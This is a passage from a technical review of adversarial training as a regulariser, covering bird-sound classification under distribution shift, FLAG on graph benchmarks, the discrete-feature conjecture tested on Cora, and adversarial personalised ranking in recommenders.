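The best amount of noise also varied between properties. Godwin and colleagues used one noise level for all of QM9. For one property, a measure of how far a molecule's electrons spread, the error was 0.70 with noise and 0.33 without. Comparing noise with gradients at only one noise level could therefore understate how well noise works.

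The gains were smaller on OGB's graphs, which have no atom positions. On ogbg-molpcba, Godwin and colleagues changed 5% of the node and edge features at random and trained the network to restore them, which raised average precision from 27.6 to 28.1. On ogbn-arxiv, a GCN's accuracy rose from 72.39% to 72.52%, which is within the variation between runs.

Noisy Nodes has no adversarial version in these experiments, so it cannot show whether following the gradient would work better than noise. Yang and colleagues compared the two on graphs. The methods nearly tied, 11 settings to 10, when they perturbed hidden states, and random noise scored higher in 14 of 21 settings when they perturbed node features. A 14 to 7 split could easily arise by chance. Their adversarial perturbations also came from a trained generator, so FLAG's gradient steps still have not been compared directly with noise of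 the same strength.

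## Bird recordings: gains when test data differ from training data

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained bird-sound classifiers on close recordings of single birds and tested them on long recordings of whole habitats. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, they found that adversarial training raised the average clean score of both networks they tried. But their method also perturbs the network's weights, so the input perturbation may account for only part of the gain. On graph datasets built so that training and test data differ, FLAG has improved results about as often as it has worsened them.

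### From close recordings to soundscapes

The training recordings come from Xeno-Canto, an online collection whose recordings typically feature one clearly audible bird. The test recordings, called soundscapes, come from stationary sensors at seven sites and contain background noise and several species calling at once. For each site, the network trains only on the species it will be tested on, so a low score cannot be due to unfamiliar species.

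The network receives each five-second clip as a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the loudness at each pitch and moment. Heinrich and colleagues standardised these numbers, so a radius of 0.1 lets each one change by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Their ordinary training, the baseline for adversarial training, included background noise, masked stretches of sound and mixtures of up to three recordings, so it already imitated some features of a soundscape.

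Both networks have about 88 million weights and share a backbone. ConvNeXt puts a linear classifier on top of it, while AudioProtoPNet compares parts of the spectrogram with 20 learned prototypes for each species.

### Two perturbations and a weight change

Both versions of the method perturb the spectrogram with a single FGSM step, but they follow different gradients. The loss-raising version follows the gradient of the classification loss, as FLAG does. The embedding version tries to move the network's internal representation of the clip as far as possible from its original direction. If z is the clean embedding and z′ the perturbed one, it maximises the cosine distance

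$$1 - \max\left(0, \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z' \rVert}\right)$$

averaged over all positions in the embedding, which is itself a grid.

This distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean input. Virtual adversarial training avoids the same problem with a small random displacement. Heinrich and colleagues slightly randomise the weights while they compute the perturbation, but measure the distance from the embedding under the original weights. The distance therefore starts above zero, and its gradient gives the step a direction.

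Once it has the perturbation δ, the method trains the weights θ on

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta), f_{\theta+v}(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here f gives the network's score for each species. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean clip. The second compares the predictions for the perturbed and clean clips, as in TRADES, and λ = 1 makes the two terms count equally. Both terms use network weights shifted by v, a change chosen to raise the loss and limited to 0.5% of the norm of each layer's weights. This shift is meant to flatten the loss, as in Xue and colleagues' method for graphs.

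### Scores at the seven sites

The main measure is class mean average precision (cmAP). A species' average precision is high if clips containing it score higher than clips without it, and cmAP averages this over the species. The table shows clean cmAP with ordinary training and with the loss-raising version at a radius of 0.1, along with an estimate of how much each site's recordings differ from the training recordings.

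| Site | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 10,925 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Europe | 8,724 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods, north-eastern US | 7,945 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
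| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| Mean | – | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

The largest relative gains, 24% and 28%, were at the noisy Amazon site, although scores at Sapsucker Woods rose by as much or more in absolute terms. Scores barely changed at the European site, where the baseline was already high, and ConvNeXt's score fell by 0.01 in Hawaii. The embedding version helped less, with mean scores of 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet, and it lowered ConvNeXt's score in the High Sierra from 0.46 to 0.43.

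Heinrich and colleagues trained each network five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so we don't know how much test scores vary between runs. Differences of 0.01 therefore mean little, but gains of 0.05 or more at several sites are harder to attribute to chance. The results are also weaker on the other measures. For ConvNeXt, the share of clips whose top-scoring species was present rose only from 56% to 57% on average across the sites. In the High Sierra it fell from 61% to 53%, although cmAP rose slightly there.

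### Does a larger shift bring a larger gain?

Distribution shift could explain why adversarial training helped here. A network trained on close recordings can use any pattern that predicts the species in them, including faint ones that depend on the recording method. In a soundscape, those patterns may disappear or suggest the wrong species. Adversarial training discourages reliance on patterns that a small change can reverse, so it should help most where the test data differ most from the training data. The medical-image results and AdvProp's larger gains on difficult and altered photographs fit this explanation.

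To test the idea, Heinrich and colleagues passed training and test clips through Perch v2, a separate bioacoustics model. For each species, they compared the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings, then averaged the distances for each site. The rank correlation between this average distance and the gain in cmAP, averaged over the two networks, was 0.75 for the embedding version and 0.43 for the loss-raising version.

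Seven sites are too few to establish that shift and gain are related. If they were unrelated, a rank correlation of 0.75 or stronger, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time, and one of 0.43 or stronger about a third of the time. The more effective version of the method had the weaker correlation.

The individual sites give mixed support. The Amazon and Hawaii had nearly the same baseline scores, but only the Amazon, with its much larger shift, had a gain. But the four sites with the smallest shifts have estimated shifts within 5% of one another, and their gains range from almost nothing to 0.07. An eighth dataset, from the Powdermill reserve in the eastern United States, had a similar shift of 7,924 and gains of 0.09 and 0.10, larger than at any test site. Heinrich and colleagues left it out of the correlation because they had used it to choose the radius.

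A more direct test would compare the gain on soundscapes with the gain on close recordings held out from training. Heinrich and colleagues had such recordings for validation but did not report cmAP on them.

### How much comes from perturbing the input?

The Powdermill cmAP scores for the loss-raising version suggest that much of the gain does not depend on the size of the input perturbation.

| Training radius | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
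|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

At a radius of 0.001, both networks already had at least two thirds of the gain they reached at 0.1, although a gradient penalty would be about a hundred times weaker at the smaller radius. This suggests that something in the method besides a gradient penalty helps. The smaller perturbation is still not negligible, since a ten-step attack of that size removed about a tenth of the ordinary networks' cmAP on the same recordings.

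The weight perturbation is an obvious candidate, since it stays the same at every input radius. The comparison term may also regularise the network by itself. The loss between two identical predictions is zero only if the network is completely certain, so this term can affect training even when δ = 0. Runs with a radius of zero, with and without the weight perturbation, would separate these effects, but Heinrich and colleagues do not report any. On ogbn-proteins, Xue and colleagues found that perturbing the weights alone hardly changed the score, so the benefit of weight perturbation on bird sounds is far from certain.

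### Better generalisation without strong robustness

The same networks remained easy to attack. Heinrich and colleagues measured robustness with ten-step PGD and a score equal to e raised to the power 1 − (clean cmAP ÷ attacked cmAP). The score is 1 if the attack leaves cmAP unchanged, 0.37 if it halves cmAP, and 0.02 if it cuts cmAP to a fifth. The table gives AudioProtoPNet's scores with ordinary training, then with the loss-raising version of adversarial training.

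| Attack radius | Attack on the loss | Attack on the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.84 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.35 |

Adversarial training substantially protected networks against attacks on the embedding. Against attacks on the loss, it helped a little at a radius of 0.01, but at 0.05 and above every network lost more than four fifths of its clean cmAP, even though training had used a radius of 0.1. One likely reason is that training took one ascent step, while the attack took ten. The gain in clean cmAP therefore did not require strong robustness to attacks on the loss.

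### The earlier argument for adversarial augmentation under shift

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, had already proposed adversarial examples as a way to prepare for unknown test data. Their objective replaces the worst perturbation of each input with the worst distribution of inputs near the training distribution P₀:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, D(P, P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[ L(\theta, x, y) \big]$$

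D measures how far the training data would have to move to turn P₀ into P. If the test distribution lies within distance ρ of P₀, the model's loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimises.

The distance applies to the network's last hidden layer. A greyscale digit and a coloured copy differ in almost every pixel but may have similar representations, so a perturbation can change the image a great deal at little cost. In practice, Volpi and colleagues replace the limit ρ with a charge for distance. Starting from an input x with representation z(x), they use gradient ascent to find

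$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert_2^2$$

They add the resulting images to the training set with their original labels, keep the clean images, and continue training. They can repeat the process to move further from the original data.

This objective also acts as a gradient penalty. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation. To first order, a move d raises the loss by g·d and the distance term subtracts γ‖d‖²/2, so the best move is g/γ and the net increase is ‖g‖²/(2γ). Examples with steeper gradients therefore move further, whereas a fixed radius moves every example the same distance. The penalty is proportional to ‖g‖² rather than the ‖g‖ of a fixed radius, so it concentrates on the examples where the network is most sensitive.

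Volpi and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other collections. Their method raised accuracy on house numbers, synthetic digits and MNIST digits with altered colours and backgrounds, but lowered it on USPS, a set of handwritten digits very similar to MNIST. Because the same network was tested on both similar and dissimilar data, this is better evidence for the distribution-shift explanation than the correlation across bird sites. On the three dissimilar sets, the method also beat dropout, and it worked better when distances were measured in the hidden layer than between pixels.

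On simulated street scenes, the method usually improved object labelling in unfamiliar places and weather. The improvement was most reliable when the training images were night scenes, because ordinary networks trained on them became strongly biased towards darkness.

The guarantee is of little use for perturbations as small as those in the bird study. Wind, distance and other birds presumably change a spectrogram by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the soundscapes would lie far outside the region that training covers. If small perturbations help there, they probably do so by changing which patterns the network relies on, since they are too small to imitate the test recordings.

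### FLAG on graphs built around distribution shift

OGB's test sets also differ from its training sets, so distribution shift might explain FLAG's gains there. Kong and colleagues write that the effects of adversarial augmentation on generalisation are not entirely understood. *GOOD* (2022), a collection of graph datasets with deliberate shifts, distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the test graphs have features that never appeared in training, but the same rule determines the label. In a concept shift, also called a correlation shift, familiar features become associated with different labels.

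In *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift*, Sui, Wu and colleagues (2022) used FLAG as a baseline on seven covariate shifts across four datasets. Motif contains artificial graphs in which a small pattern determines the label and the rest of the graph, called the base, is irrelevant to it. CMNIST contains graphs made from coloured digits, and the other two datasets contain molecules. Scores are accuracy for Motif and CMNIST, and ROC-AUC for the molecules.

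| Dataset | What is new in the test graphs | Ordinary training | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Base | 68.66 ± 4.25 | 61.12 ± 5.39 |
| Motif | Size | 51.74 ± 2.88 | 51.66 ± 4.14 |
| CMNIST | Colour | 28.60 ± 1.87 | 32.30 ± 2.69 |
| Molbbbp | Scaffold | 68.10 ± 1.68 | 67.69 ± 2.36 |
| Molbbbp | Size | 78.29 ± 3.76 | 79.26 ± 2.26 |
| Molhiv | Scaffold | 69.58 ± 2.51 | 68.45 ± 2.30 |
| Molhiv | Size | 59.94 ± 2.37 | 60.59 ± 2.95 |

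FLAG scored higher on three splits and lower on four, but only two of these differences exceed the spread between runs. One is a gain on CMNIST, where the shift is in colour, a node feature. The other is a loss on Motif, where the test graphs have a new structure. FLAG perturbs features but not structure, so these results are consistent with it helping only when features shift, though two cases are weak evidence.

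Sui and colleagues also estimated how far FLAG moves the training graphs, on a scale where 0 means two distributions cover the same graphs and 1 means they have none in common. On the four splits they measured, the perturbed graphs were at most 0.003 from the originals, while the training and test graphs were 0.42 to 0.56 apart. FLAG therefore does not generate graphs like those in the test data. Larger shifts do not necessarily help, since deleting random edges moved the graphs by 0.63 to 0.85 and cut accuracy on the Motif base split to 45.08%.

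Sui and colleagues' method, AIA, builds on the objective that Volpi and colleagues used. It trains one network to mask nodes and edges in the most damaging way and another to protect the parts of the graph that determine the label. AIA beat ordinary training on all seven splits. A version with random masks also beat ordinary training, but by less, so choosing the masks adversarially seems to have helped.

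In *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift*, Zeng and Gan (2025) tested FLAG on five more molecular datasets. In the size splits, networks are trained on large molecules and tested on small ones. The table gives ROC-AUC without FLAG, then with it.

| Dataset | New sizes | New scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Molbace | 82.22 → 83.56 | 76.62 → 76.93 |
| Molsider | 56.82 → 52.09 | 55.50 → 58.65 |
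| Moltox21 | 70.43 → 65.72 | 74.07 → 75.88 |
| Moltoxcast | 62.98 → 65.98 | 63.34 → 62.81 |
| Molclintox | 87.59 → 84.99 | 85.94 → 86.83 |

FLAG helped in six of these ten cases but lost 0.2 points on average. It gained an average of 1.1 points with new scaffolds and lost an average of 1.5 with new sizes. AIA was also less reliable in these tests than in its inventors' own, beating ordinary training in six of the ten.

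The largest gain came under a correlation shift. Zeng and Gan report that FLAG raised ROC-AUC from 52.24 to 73.17 on Molhiv with a size-based split. However, the baseline was barely better than guessing, and three unrelated methods also scored between 69 and 74. With ordinary training, the model may have learned a misleading link between size and label that several different changes to training can break. On the other three correlation shifts, FLAG raised the score by 1.2 points in one case and lowered it by 0.9 and 2.3 points in the other two.

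## Whether discrete features explain the difference: the Cora experiment

Kong and colleagues conjecture that whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy in a domain depends more on the input data than on the architecture. On this view, perturbations help when features are discrete, such as whether a paper contains a given word, and hurt when features are continuous, such as the brightness of a pixel. There is little evidence for this, and most of the node features on which FLAG succeeded are continuous.

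The idea is plausible because if a feature can only be 0 or 1, a value of 0.01 can only mean 0, and a network loses nothing by ignoring the difference. If the feature is continuous, 0.51 may mean something different from 0.50, and a network that learns to ignore the difference loses information.

### Networks that ignore the graph

To separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, Kong and colleagues applied FLAG to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which classify each node from its own features and ignore the edges. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which introduced OGB, gives the scores without FLAG.

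| Dataset | Training accuracy, without FLAG | Test accuracy, without FLAG | Test accuracy, with FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | 84.03% | 61.06% | 62.41% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 63.58% | 55.50% | 56.02% |

The gain on ogbn-arxiv is small but more than five times its standard error, so FLAG can help without message passing. The effect can still depend on the architecture. With shared batch-norm statistics, training on the same photographs hurt ResNet-50 but helped EfficientNet-B7, and on Pubmed FLAG helped the GCN but hurt the GAT.

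Overfitting could explain the MLP results equally well. On ogbn-products, the gap between training and test accuracy was 23 points and FLAG added 1.35 points, while on ogbn-arxiv the gap was 8 points and FLAG added 0.52 points. The step size was also ten times larger on ogbn-products (0.02 vs. 0.002).

### How OGB builds its node features

Kong and colleagues describe the ogbn-products features as binary "bag-of-words" features, each recording whether a product's description contains a certain word. But OGB uses principal component analysis to compress the word features into 100 weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. Each sum covers thousands of words and can take almost any value, so the resulting features are not binary.

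The ogbn-arxiv features are continuous too. Each paper's feature vector is the 128-dimensional average of the embeddings of the words in its title and abstract. The table shows what FLAG perturbs on five OGB datasets and how much FLAG changed the test scores.

| Dataset | What FLAG perturbs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | Compressed word features | −0.37 to +2.31 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Averaged word embeddings | +0.06 to +0.70 |
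| ogbn-mag | Word embeddings for each paper | +0.59 |
| ogbn-proteins | Averages or sums of edge features between 0 and 1 | −1.11 to +0.16 |
| ogbg-molpcba | Learned embeddings of atom codes | +0.59 to +1.31 |

Only the molecules in the last row start from discrete codes. The losses on ogbn-proteins fit the conjecture, but the gains on the three datasets above it do not.

The small citation graphs provide another test of the conjecture. Cora and Citeseer record each word as 0 or 1, while *VQGraph* (2023) describes Pubmed's features as TF-IDF weights, which depend on how often a word occurs in a paper and how rare it is elsewhere. If the conjecture is right, FLAG should do better on Cora and Citeseer than on Pubmed. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, a GCN with FLAG gained more accuracy on Pubmed than on Cora and lost accuracy on Citeseer. Those changes could be due to chance, though Xue and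 colleagues found a clear gain on Pubmed.

### Adding noise to Cora

The most direct evidence for the conjecture is an experiment by Kong and colleagues, who trained a GCN on Cora with FGSM perturbations. With the original features, this GCN was more accurate than one trained without them perturbed. Kong and colleagues then made the features continuous by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As σ grew, FGSM training began to lower accuracy.

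The noise also destroys information. Suppose a paper contains 20 of Cora's 1,433 words, and we count a word as present if its noisy value is above 0.5.

| σ | Real words still counted | False words counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | about 20 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 224 |
| 1 | 14 | 436 |

At σ = 0.1 every feature is already continuous, but the real words can still be distinguished from the noise. By σ = 0.25 the noise has created more false words than there are real ones. If continuity were the problem, FGSM should do harm even at the smallest noise level. Harm that appears only as the noise grows fits a loss of signal at least as well as it fits continuity.

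The noise also changes how strongly a given step regularises the network. In the example, the root-mean-square feature value rises from 0.12 without noise to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, so a fixed step becomes less than a quarter as large relative to the features. But noisy features are harder to fit, and in linear regression larger errors strengthen the adversarial penalty. Because these effects oppose each other, a fair test would retune the radius at each noise level. If Kong and colleagues drew new noise for every update, the noise was itself a regulariser and left less overfitting for FGSM to reduce.

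Kong and colleagues also cite MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. But adversarial training helped on MNIST mainly when training images were scarce. With about 100 images, it sometimes helped slightly on CIFAR-10 too, whose pixels are continuous.

Other results count against the conjecture. AdvProp improved results on photographs and the bird-sound method improved them on spectrograms, though both kinds of data are continuous. The bird-sound method, however, also perturbs the weights. FLAG lowered some scores on molecules and FreeLB lowered some on text, even though atom types and words are discrete.

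### Recommender systems: discrete users and items

A recommender system's basic inputs are the identities of users and items, which are purely discrete. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) therefore perturbs the embeddings of users and items, much as FLAG perturbs the embeddings of atom types.

Their model, matrix factorisation, gives each user u an embedding p and each item i an embedding q, and scores the pair by the inner product of the two. Ordinary training takes an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not, and uses the loss

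$$-\ln \sigma\big( p_u^\top q_i - p_u^\top q_j \big)$$

where σ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen item scores much higher. Adversarial personalised ranking (APR) adds a second copy of this loss, computed after moving each embedding a distance ε along its gradient. The embeddings are also the model's weights, so APR perturbs weights rather than inputs.

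He and colleagues first trained the model with ordinary training for 1,000 epochs, then switched to APR. Continuing ordinary training instead brought little improvement, so extra training time does not explain APR's gains. Each score below is the share of users for whom a held-out item appeared among the top 100 recommendations. The second column shows the number of weights per recorded choice in the dataset.

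| Dataset | Weights per recorded choice | Ordinary | APR | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 2.8 | 34.03% | 35.95% | 5.6% |
| Yelp | 4.5 | 17.21% | 18.85% | 9.5% |
| Gowalla | 5.5 | 50.72% | 57.63% | 13.6% |

The inputs are equally discrete in all three datasets, but the gain was larger where the model had more weights for each recorded choice. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but He and colleagues also varied the embedding size from 4 to 64 numbers within each dataset and found smaller gains with small embeddings. Both results suggest that APR helps by reducing overfitting.

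The gains also depended on the radius. A value of 0.5 worked well on all three datasets, values below 0.1 had little effect, and performance fell sharply above 1. APR also lengthened the embeddings, which weakens the effect of a perturbation of fixed length, whereas an ordinary ℓ2 penalty shortened them.

*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) reports that APR raised accuracy by 2% to 5% on two datasets, but it favoured popular items more strongly and did not improve the novelty or range of its recommendations.

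Some recommenders also use continuous features, which allows a rough comparison. AMR, a method described in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020), perturbs the features that an image network extracts from product photographs. In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), AMR raised one clean score from 0.3122 to 0.3145, a relative gain of 0.7%, and five others by less than 0.001. This gives the conjecture some support, because APR's gains on discrete identities were much larger. But the models and data differed, and the image features came from a pretrained network, which may have left less overfitting to correct.

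### A theory without discrete features

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, try to explain why methods like APR improve recommendations when adversarial training so often hurts image classifiers. They analyse a simplified system with one item, which each user likes or dislikes, and draw the users' embeddings from Gaussian distributions. They prove that, after some ordinary training, one epoch of adversarial training reduces the error more than another ordinary epoch if ε is below a limit proportional to the length of the embeddings. The perturbed embeddings are continuous, so the result does not depend on discreteness.

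The theorem is weaker support for perturbation than it looks. In their formulas, adversarial training multiplies the useful part of each update by

$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1 - \eta\lambda\varepsilon / \lVert u \rVert}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight of the adversarial loss and ‖u‖ is the length of the user's embedding. With η = 0.01, λ = 1, ε = 0.5 and ‖u‖ = 1, the factor is 2.01. Adding a second copy of the loss accounts for the 2, and the perturbation adds only half a per cent. The theorem therefore mostly describes faster learning, which cannot be the whole explanation for He and colleagues' gains, because their model had nearly stopped improving under ordinary training. In this example the theorem would also allow any radius up to 100, far above the level at which APR failed in practice.

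The theory led to a useful method, PamaCF, in which Zhang and colleagues gave users with longer embeddings a larger radius. The table shows recall on clean data, measured as the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20 recommendations.

| Dataset | Ordinary | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 11.35% | 13.06% | 13.48% |
| Yelp2018 | 3.76% | 4.09% | 4.18% |
| MIND (news) | 1.20% | 1.22% | 1.30% |

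On MIND, PamaCF's gain was five times APR's, even though their inputs were equally discrete. A comparison between discrete and continuous data could therefore be misleading unless researchers tune the perturbation radius to the scale of each.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better version of the Cora experiment would compare two kinds of noise on ogbn-arxiv. OGB supplies the papers' titles and abstracts, so researchers could rebuild the features as zeros and ones. They would add Gaussian noise to one copy of the features and flip some zeros and some ones in the other. Flipping loses information but keeps the features discrete. They would choose the number of flips so that ordinary training scored the same on both copies.

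If FLAG helped on the flipped copy and hurt on the Gaussian one, discreteness would be the likely cause. If it had the same effect on both, the loss of signal could explain the Cora result. Researchers would tune the step size separately for each copy on validation data to rule out scale as the cause. They would also repeat the comparison with training sets ranging from about a thousand papers to the full 91,000 to rule out the amount of data.

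Another test would be to multiply the 0/1 feature matrix by a random rotation, which makes the features continuous without losing information. Each feature becomes a weighted sum of many words, but the distances between papers stay the same, and the network's first layer can learn to undo the rotation. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging perturbation rotates with the data, so the rotation should make little difference. FLAG's sign steps depend on the choice of features, so comparing them with ℓ2 steps would show whether any advantage of discrete features comes from the norm.

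Distribution shift needs a separate check, which is easy to do on ogbn-products. *Open Graph Benchmark* reports that GraphSAGE scores 78.50% with the official split by sales rank, almost 16 points below its training accuracy. With a random split of the same proportions, it scores 88.20%, and the gap is about one point. Both splits use the same features, so if FLAG's gain disappeared under the random split, the type of feature could not be the reason.
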